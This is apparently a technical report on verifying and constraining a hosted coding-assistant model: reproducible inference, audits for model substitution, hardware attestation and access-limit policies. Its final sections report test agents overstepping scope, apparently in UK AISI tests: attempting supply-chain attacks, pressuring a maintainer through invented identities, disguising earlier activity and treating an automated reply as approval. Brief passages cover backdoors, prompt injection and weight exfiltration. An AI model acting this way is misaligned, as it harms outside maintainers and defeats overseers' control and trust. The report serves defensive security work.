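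| MarginGate on Llama-3.1-8B | Chu and colleagues | 29% more time in batches of 8, 74% in batches of 64 |
| BlockLock with fixed rows | Qi and colleagues | 0.5% to 0.8% more time |

The tests used different hardware, models and baselines, so the table is a poor guide to which method is fastest. A job that takes 34% more time produces about 25% fewer tokens per second, so the two sets of SGLang measurements roughly agree. BlockLock's very low figure was measured against ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. A specialised serving program may be a harder baseline to match.

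LLM-42 and MarginGate save the most when few requests need a deterministic answer. That suits planned work such as release tests and audits, where the team knows in advance which requests matter. The team can't know in advance which requests will be attacks, so to be able to replay the one that led to the deleted code, it would have to mark every request that lets the assistant run commands, which is nearly all of them.

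### Repeating an answer on unmodified software

Cankaya offers a way to investigate past requests while letting the live server keep its fast kernels. If the order of addition depends on known conditions, an investigator can recreate those conditions afterwards. Cankaya ran models on unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. When the GPU model, software versions, precision, parallelism and batch size were the same, repeated runs produced the same words and probabilities that matched to the last bit. In Transformers, internal values also matched to the last bit.

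The investigator may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of the small model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million tested values exactly. The program covers only some architectures, and recomputing answers this way is slow, but an auditor can check a random sample. If an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, recomputing 3,200 randomly chosen ones has a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified record.

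The server also has to log the batch size for each step. If it processes new prompts and half-finished answers together, as many servers do, it must also log the length of each and whether it is a prompt or an answer. This makes the comparison a simple pass or fail. Even a backdoor that leaves the chosen words unchanged would probably alter the last digits of some probabilities.

Batch-invariant kernels also have an unexpected disadvantage, which is that an auditor can't tell from the outputs whether an operator has secretly added extra requests to a batch. With ordinary kernels, the extra requests change the rounding of the others, which an auditor can detect.

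Some software doesn't produce exactly the same results on every run. Certain kernels for quantized models add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Qwen3-8B gave different probabilities on each run with one such kernel and identical ones with another kernel for the same quantization method. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem on H100 GPUs, where the default attention program gave varying results even when the server handled one request at a time. In one run, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token first and changed the rest of the answer. The variation stopped when they disabled that program.

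Prefix caching may be another source of variation. Many serving programs save the work done on the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. According to Pape and colleagues, this changes the order in which numbers are added. When they sent vLLM one request at a time at temperature zero, one model's score on a set of science questions still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. They do not identify the cause of that variation, but a team that wants exact repeats should turn prefix caching off or log when the server uses it.

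The coding-assistant team would probably serve its GGUF file with llama.cpp, which Cankaya did not test. Pape and colleagues ran each test 12 times with llama.cpp, and each of the four models with complete results got the same scores on mathematics, science and coding questions every time. This is encouraging, but identical scores don't prove identical probabilities, and the models were not quantized to very low precision. The team can check its own server by sending the same request repeatedly, with no other traffic, and comparing the probabilities.

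### The same weights in different serving software

Rounding is often a smaller problem than the serving program's hidden settings. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five serving programs and compared the results with those from the Transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, GPU and precision the same, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time.

The largest difference was on school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B also scored about ten points lower in Ollama. For each of the other three models, scores on this test differed by no more than 0.4 points between programs.

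The researchers traced much of the loss to two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token, even though the prompt already contained one and the researchers had asked for the prompt to go through unchanged. Without the extra token, the DeepSeek model's score rose by 7.35 points and Llama's by 8.34. Ollama also penalised repeated words, which is a handicap in mathematics, where the same numbers and terms recur. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points.

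The extra token has much the same effect as an edited chat template, but a digest check would not find it, because the serving program adds it after loading the files. A team whose score drops by ten points after a release should compare the exact tokens that reach the model as well as the files.

After the researchers corrected such settings, smaller differences remained. Turning off prefix caching in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on the science questions by 3.54 points, or seven questions out of 198. LMDeploy, another serving program, picked arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores. No single optimization made models consistently better or worse.

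The choice of program also affected safety. The DeepSeek model's rate of compliance with a standard set of prompts designed to make models produce harmful content varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. An attacker can exploit such differences. Pape and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of backdoors that respond to the numerical quirks of a particular platform. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test in one environment and misbehave in another, so the final tests should run on the same software and hardware as the live service.

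Published test scores rarely come with enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the deployment. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 recent conference papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Only 36% of the papers that shared no code named the serving program, and about 63% of those that linked to a GitHub repository provided a list of the required software. Someone who downloads a model and gets a different score from the published one often cannot tell whether the cause is the model file or the setup.

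### When a stated tolerance is enough

*Exact* reproduction is worth the effort when a single answer matters, as in the investigation of the deleted code, or when the person running the server may be the attacker. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) similarly frames the choice as a question of which parts of the system must be deterministic for a given purpose and how much effort that takes.

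For routine release checks, a tolerance is usually enough. The team can run the approved system several times, note the range of its scores, and investigate any release that scores outside it. If repeated runs score between 84% and 85%, a release that scores 74% has something wrong with it, whether the cause is a repetition penalty or a tampered template. A release containing a backdoor with a rare trigger would still score well within the range.

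The tolerance must also reflect the conditions under which the system runs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. The accuracy of the same DeepSeek model changed by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. A tolerance wide enough to cover those differences would hide most faults. The team can set a much narrower one if it first holds the hardware and software constant.

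Comparing whole answers exaggerates small differences, because one changed token can alter everything after it. It is better to give the rebuilt system the recorded answer token by token and compare the probabilities at each step, so that an early change doesn't affect later comparisons. Statistical tests can then show whether the remaining differences are larger than rounding would explain. For an agent, the team should also compare the commands, since a different file path matters much more than a harmless difference in wording.

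For the coding assistant, the team could reasonably use a tolerance for release tests, keep the fast kernels for daily work, and log the batch size with each request. If traffic is light, the team could instead process one request at a time, which removes the effect of batching.

### Repeating a training run

Training is harder to repeat than answering, because it also runs the calculation backwards to work out how to adjust each weight. Some kernels for this step add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Deterministic replacements exist but can require more computation. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one common attention kernel avoids the problem by doing 40% more arithmetic in this step.

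LMSYS reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. The answers had to be deterministic because the model trains on them, so one different token would make the runs diverge. The engineers also had to use an older attention kernel, fix how the GPUs exchange data and switch on deterministic modes in several libraries.

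Identical curves are strong evidence that the runs matched, but LMSYS does not report comparing digests of the final weights, which would settle whether they did. The result also concerns further training of a fairly small model, so it does not show that anyone could repeat the original training of a large one, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. Even if that training were perfectly deterministic, few outsiders could afford to check it.

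Reproducing an adapter is more realistic. The coding-assistant team could record the digests of its data, the order of the examples, the random seed, the software versions and the GPU model, then train the adapter twice with deterministic settings. If the two adapters have the same digest, the training process is repeatable, and an auditor with access to the company's code can later confirm that the deployed adapter came from that data. An insider who had secretly added poisoned examples would then have to record them or leave an adapter that nobody could reproduce.

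## Is the approved model the one that answers?

A file check covers a model only until it loads, and a company that rents a model as a service can't check the files at all. Suppose the coding-assistant team outgrows its own machines and pays a hosting company to run the open-weight model. The team sends requests to an endpoint, the network address where the service accepts them, and gets text back. The reply usually includes a model name, but the provider can put any name there.

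Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, call the property at stake service integrity. Let $M^*$ be the model the customer ordered and $S$ the service that actually answers. For every request $x$, the definition requires

$$D\big(S(x),\,M^*(x)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions of possible answers, and $\epsilon$ allows for the harmless rounding differences described in the previous section. The bill must also match the number of tokens the service used.

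A provider can break this condition by substituting a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution from dilution, in which only some requests go to the cheaper model. A provider can also quantize the right model without telling anyone, or put different instructions in front of the user's text. An intruder on the server can change the weights in memory after the file check passes.

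Some failures are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts produced replies with Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some services had only a 61% to 72% match with the reference version's tool-calling behaviour.

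### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A customer who sees only text can collect answers from the endpoint, collect more from a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

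$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the endpoint, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. If both sources run the same model, answers are as similar across the two sets as within each set, and the three terms cancel. For $k$, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers match. The test raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would explain.

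With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across a range of alterations. In mid-2024 the researchers audited 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models at nine commercial providers. Eleven produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Those results are more than two years old, and they don't show whether the cause was quantization, another model or a software setting.

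*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance to an agent's choice of tools, which is closer to what the coding-assistant team cares about. Its similarity score is 1 if the agent chose the same option for the same type of request, and 0 otherwise. The squared distance is then the sum of the squared differences in how often the agent picks each option. Suppose the trusted copy opens a file in 70% of trials and runs a command in 30%, while the endpoint does each in 50%. The squared distance is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$.

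Dilution, where only a fraction $\rho$ of requests go to the substitute, is much harder to detect because the squared distance shrinks to $\rho^2$ times its value under full substitution. At 10%, the squared distance is a hundredth as large, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many samples for the same statistical power.

*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an audit against a single reference deployment confuses legitimate differences between providers, such as their serving software, with model substitution. It therefore accepts an audit method only if the method flags each honest provider in the evaluation at most 10% of the time, and if this result holds in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations.

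*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* takes a narrower view of what an audit should look for, leaving out changes to temperature and decoding because they earn a provider nothing extra when customers pay by the token. That makes sense for catching fraud, but an intruder has other motives, so a security team should care about these changes too.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at picking random numbers. Asked for one between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such habits to identify models. Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a colour or an animal, in four languages, which made 40 combinations of task and language, each with its own distribution of answers.

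For each combination, Bruckner compared distributions $p$ and $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Averaged over all the combinations, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

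An auditor has to choose a threshold distance above which to reject an endpoint. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest endpoints as often as it accepts substitutes. Asking more questions lowers this rate, but slowly.

| Task–language combinations | Queries, at 15 each | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
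| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 queries costs from hundredths of a cent to a few cents. The whole study, with 326,047 responses, cost $34.44. At that price, a team could check an endpoint every day. With a 7.3% error rate, daily checks would produce a false alarm about every two weeks, so the team should repeat the audit before acting on an alarm.

A real audit would probably have higher error rates than these. The two halves of each model's answers came from the same collection run, whereas an auditor usually compares an endpoint with a reference hosted elsewhere. Bruckner found that the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from a different provider. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random mismatch as more suspicious than a random match, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The substitutes in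 the test were also entirely different models, so the error rates don't apply to a quantized copy of the approved model.

The study also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. The typical distance between different models is 0.463, well above that threshold, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing it as a larger gap than two distinct models typically show. For example, the distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392. The largest distance, between two hosts of a small Llama model, was 0.716. Bruckner lists updated weights, authorised quantization and caching as possible innocent causes.

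A dishonest provider could recognise the published questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for each audit, but did not test whether this changes the fingerprint. The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, because their one-word replies come from a different process.

### Replaying an answer with a shared seed

A customer who has the weights can check the individual tokens of an answer. Karvonen and colleagues do this with Token-DiFR, which relies on the way common serving software picks tokens. The software adds a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's score $\ell_i$ for each possible token $i$, then picks the token with the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the same weights, settings and seed can work out which token should come next.

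The verifier feeds the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating them. For each position, let $v$ be the token the verifier would have picked and $c$ the one the provider returned. The mismatch score is

$$\delta=(\ell_v+Tg_v)-(\ell_c+Tg_c).$$

If the tokens agree, the score is zero. A small positive score suggests that rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and a large one means the provider's token was never a plausible choice. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the scores over many tokens.

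It needs many because even a misconfigured model often produces more than 95% of the same tokens as the correct one. The researchers tested three open-weight models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. These are the AUCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three:

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
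| Stored attention data reduced to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

At a false-alarm rate under 1%, 4-bit quantization took closer to 1,000 tokens to detect reliably. The small temperature change still could not be detected at that rate with 10,000 tokens, partly because the honest samples came from two types of GPU and varied more. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all of these changes.

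The shared seed makes cheating difficult. A simpler check measures how likely the returned tokens are on average under the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by quantizing the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average looked right. Token-DiFR still caught the change, because the seed leaves almost no choice of token. The customer should pick the seed, since a provider could otherwise try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers.

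Many providers don't let customers set a seed and reproduce the random numbers it generates. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to reproduce, so customers can run the check without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens for each. Groq's scores were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference, and their weights may well have been correct.

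A dishonest provider could pass this audit by serving the real model only at temperature zero. The team would then need the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure to check its ordinary traffic. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

### Fingerprints of activations

The tokens in an answer are limited evidence of which model produced it, because different calculations often lead to the same token. A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, differ even when the token is the same. A provider can send a compact fingerprint of the activations with each answer, and a verifier who has the model's weights can run the same text through the model and check whether the fingerprint matches.

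In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) fingerprint an answer by recording the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. In their tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this result. They found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization. When they trained a separate classifier on TOPLOC's measurements, it detected 4-bit quantization within a few tokens, so the weakness lies in the threshold.

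Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that both sides generate from a shared seed. The product $Pa$ is a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves distances between activations. The verifier computes its own activations $\hat a$ and measures $\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert$. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. For the harder 8-bit change, with different GPUs on each side, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

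*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC. The project trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning on computers owned by many different people, any of whom could have submitted fake work. Verifiers checked the answers up to 100 times as fast as contributors generated them. The project rewarded contributors for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones. Because contributors didn't know which batches the verifiers would sample, cheating on any batch was risky.

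A fingerprint shows that the correct model produces those activations when it processes the text, but not that the model wrote the text. An intruder could add a malicious line to the coding assistant's answer, run the altered answer through the correct model and send a perfect fingerprint. This matters more for security than for billing, because it helps an intruder but saves no computing power for a provider that wants to cut costs. Token-DiFR would give the added tokens high mismatch scores, but the verifier would notice them only if it checked that answer and didn't average their scores with those of thousands of normal tokens.

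### Recomputation and proofs

Customers of closed models such as GPT and Gemini have no weights to replay, so the provider must supply the evidence. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a system called AFTUNE, which works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model.
2. It runs the model at normal speed and saves the values that pass between groups of layers.
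3. It sends the customer hashes of those values, so it can't change them later.
4. The customer picks a random group of layers to audit.
5. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side recomputes only that group and reports whether the result matches, within a tolerance for rounding.

The weights never leave the provider. If the provider had swapped the whole model, checking any group would reveal the swap. A change to a single group is harder to find, but with 16 groups and one checked at random per audited answer, 50 audits have a 96% chance of checking the altered group at least once. AFTUNE can check fine-tuning in the same way, by dividing the training run into blocks of layers and steps. Jin and colleagues describe the overhead as modest.

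Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a random path through the network. The provider first commits to every activation with a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for hashing weights. The verifier picks one output value $a_j$ and asks for the values $a_i$ that feed into it. Using the approved weights $w_{ij}$, it checks that

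$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the network's fixed activation function. It then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the customer's original prompt. Checking isolated values would work less well, because the researchers found that differences between models tend to appear only in the later layers. A path always includes those layers and ends at an input the provider can't alter.

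The provider can produce such a proof in milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method detected every model whose behaviour was very different from the expected one, and three attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. The guarantee covers only substantial differences, though, so a lightly quantized copy might pass, as might a backdoored one when the trigger is absent. The proof also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a company that keeps its model secret may not accept.

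A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. It shows that the provider ran the exact calculation with the committed weights, without revealing them. But these proofs are slow to generate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the zkLLM system needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If each token needed its own proof, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Another system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model. A company might accept such delays for a single disputed decision, but not for a coding assistant in daily use.

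### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment lets a customer check which model a running service uses, with much less overhead. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the program it loads. The program can then hash the model's weights, template and settings. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing these hashes and a fresh random number from the customer, which prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The customer checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and that the hashes match the approved ones. The report should also include the key for the encrypted connection, so the customer knows the answers come from the same environment.

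Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in which this protection slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. It also protects the model after it has loaded, because the hardware keeps the server's other software out of the protected memory. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests on its own servers, and publishes the software images so that outsiders can inspect them.

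The signed evaluation scores that OpenSSF suggests rely on the same mechanism. The signed result contains the score and the digests of the model, the test set and the evaluation program. A customer can compare the model's digest with the one in the live service's attestation report. If they match, the service is running the model that received the score.

The score applies to the live service only if the template, system prompt and sampling settings also match, so the report should cover them. A provider could still run 20 evaluations and publish the best result, or train the model on the test questions beforehand. A customer can prevent some of this by choosing the test set and keeping it secret until the evaluation starts.

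All of this depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. Physical attacks published since 2025 have shown that someone with access to the machine can sometimes extract the key. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory chips, then observes or manipulates the encrypted data passing between them. The affected systems encrypt the same data at the same address to the same bytes every time, and these repetitions leak information. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a report for an environment that doesn't exist.

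Chip makers usually don't promise protection against physical attacks, and Jin and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from AFTUNE's guarantees. These exclusions matter a great deal for the coding-assistant team because the hosting company owns the machines. Attestation still protects well against a remote intruder or an administrator without access to the building, but against a dishonest owner it is only as strong as the data centre's physical security, which the customer can rarely inspect.

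### What a customer can check alone

Most of these methods need something from the provider.

| Method | What the customer needs | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy | Nothing |
| One-word fingerprints | Answers from a trusted copy | Nothing |
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | The weights | Nothing |
| Token-DiFR on normal traffic | The weights | Accept a seed and disclose its sampling method |
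| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The weights | Send fingerprints |
| AFTUNE | The base model's hash | Save internal values and run audits in trusted hardware |
| Path checks or zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment to the weights | Produce the proofs |
| Remote attestation | The approved digests | Use suitable hardware and share its reports |

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 50 defences, 20 of which treat the provider as a possible adversary. Customers can use only six of those 20 without the provider's help. Five of the six hide sensitive words in the customer's prompts, and the sixth is model equality testing. None of the ten cryptographic or hardware defences against the provider works without the provider's cooperation. The survey omits Token-DiFR, and its literature search ended in June 2026, a month before Bruckner's study, so customers now have slightly more options than the survey lists.

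A customer of a closed model usually has no independent copy to compare against, so statistical tests can show only that the service has changed since the customer's last sample or, if the vendor's own service is the reference, that a reseller is serving something else. None of the tests a customer can run alone verifies the bill. Providers of reasoning models charge for hidden tokens, which often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one. The CoIn method checks these counts and detected up to 94.7% of false counts, but it also requires the provider to take part. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model answered.

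The coding-assistant team is better off because its model has open weights. It can replay a sample of temperature-zero answers each week at little cost and require a reproducible seed in the hosting contract.

Even a perfect result would establish only that the expected model ran. If the approved weights contain a backdoor, the service will reproduce it and pass every check in the table. The checks would also miss prompt injection, because an assistant that obeys a planted instruction is still the right model producing the expected tokens for its input. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use seed-based replay to catch servers that smuggle out a model's weights in its answers. They note that this offers no defence if the model itself was built to leak the weights.

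## What is the running model allowed to do?

The approved model can pass every check described so far and still do things that nobody authorised. The coding assistant might delete a test that keeps failing, search the machine for passwords, or paste the company's code into a public website while looking for help with an error. When OpenAI planned safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, it considered both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Limiting what the model can do helps in both cases, because the limit applies whatever the cause.

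### Rules that a program can check

A security rule for a running model is better if a program can reliably check whether an action breaks it. A firewall can check "Connect only to these two servers" by comparing every connection with the list, but no program can reliably check "Do nothing harmful."

A run of the assistant is a series of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, such as opening a file or starting a command. A policy $\pi$ gives a verdict on each action, based on the action itself and the history $h_{i-1}$ of the run so far:

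$$\pi(a_i,h_{i-1})\in\{\text{allow},\ \text{ask},\ \text{deny}\}.$$

Enforcing a cumulative limit requires the history of earlier actions. If action $j$ uses $c_j$ of a budget $B$, the policy allows action $i$ only if $\sum_{j\le i}c_j\le B$. A run complies if every action that took effect was either allowed by the policy or approved by a person after the policy returned "ask". The policy returns "deny" for any action it doesn't mention, because nobody can list every bad action in advance.

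The team could write this policy for the coding assistant:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tools | It may search, read and edit files, run commands and tests, and propose code changes. |
| Files | It may use a temporary copy of the one repository assigned to the task. It may not open other repositories, the model's files, the logs or this policy. |
| Network | It may connect to the company's code server and to an internal, read-only store of approved software packages. |
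| Credentials | It gets one credential per task, which can read one repository, write to one new branch (a separate line of changes) and expires after an hour. |
| Spending | It may use up to one hour and $5 per task. All tasks together may cost up to $200 a day. |
| Human approval | A person must approve merging a branch into the main code, adding a software package or changing the build settings. |

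The amounts are examples, and a team would base its own on normal use.

The rules should restrict access rather than the wording of commands. A filter that blocks a particular deletion command is easy to get around, because a short script can have the same effect. If the assistant's account has no permission to delete the file, the deletion will fail however the command is written.

Approval needs to be handled by a program separate from the conversation, so that text the assistant reads or writes can't count as a "yes". The program should treat a missing reply as a refusal. The person should also approve the digest of a specific change, because otherwise the assistant could alter the code between approval and merging.

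The policy can't ensure the quality of the code. A backdoored model that writes a security hole into the assigned repository breaks none of these rules, so the reviewer who approves the merge has to look for it.

### What training does and what the system enforces

Developers train models to stay within their instructions and to ignore malicious text, which makes violations less likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but at the new rate an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also trained and tested the model with the same kind of automated attacker, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

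An instruction in the prompt doesn't enforce anything. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which it had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and no firewall blocked their access.

A firewall does enforce the limit. A successful prompt injection can still make the assistant request a forbidden address, but the connection fails.

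OpenAI calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. There is a good argument for relying on training where access limits can't help. For example, a firewall can't stop an assistant that is allowed to edit a file from editing it badly. But when a firewall or a file permission can rule out an action, the team has no reason to depend on the model's training, especially if someone else trained the model.

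### Unsanctioned actions in the UK tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some of its test agents had gone far beyond their task. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

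In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

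AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. It had also opened internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI kept the agents isolated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break through that isolation.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is a poor guide to how often the released model would do so, partly because the classifiers were off and the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

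The rules were also unclear. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't complete the task without going out of scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because an agent also went out of scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

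AISI then built a test in which everything was simulated, including the internet. With the cyber classifiers off again, AISI measured how often models carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which were published in September.

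| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

According to Help Net Security, AISI then changed the instructions to limit the scope to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so the clearer instructions did not reliably keep it within scope.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A separate approval program would have blocked the action until a person approved it.

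These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's system card, which describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI measured an average over ordinary work, while AISI used a task that gave the model a reason to attack and removed a filter that might have stopped it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving such independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card does include them.

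### Limiting the damage

Neither training nor instructions prevent every violation, so the team should limit the harm a violation can cause. Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. The other controls in this table restrict where the assistant runs, what it can contact and how long its access lasts.

| Control | Use for the coding assistant | Failure it contains | What can still go wrong |
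|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Its account can open only the assigned repository | A planted instruction tells it to delete another project | It damages the assigned repository |
| Isolation | Each task runs in its own virtual machine, which the team deletes afterwards | A malicious command damages the server or affects later tasks | A flaw in the virtual-machine software lets a program out |
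| Outbound network limits | A firewall outside the virtual machine allows two destinations | It sends code to a stranger or attacks an outside system | It misuses an allowed destination |
| Short-lived credentials | The credential covers one repository and expires after an hour | Someone steals the credential and tries to use it the next day | The thief uses it within the hour |

Isolation and network limits serve different purposes. In AISI's July incident, isolation protected AISI's own systems, but the open internet connection left outsiders exposed. A list of permitted websites would have prevented the attack on the open-source project only if it had excluded GitHub or let the agents read from GitHub but not post there. The coding assistant's package store is internal and read-only for this reason.

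These limits can fail through ordinary mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run. A misconfigured router made this easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected services directly.

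The models' safeguards were disabled and no security staff were watching the network, so the result doesn't show that a model could get past a well-monitored company's defences. It does suggest that the team should test the assistant's limits from inside its virtual machine. After every configuration change, a short script there can check that attempts to reach a forbidden address, open another repository and use an expired credential all fail.

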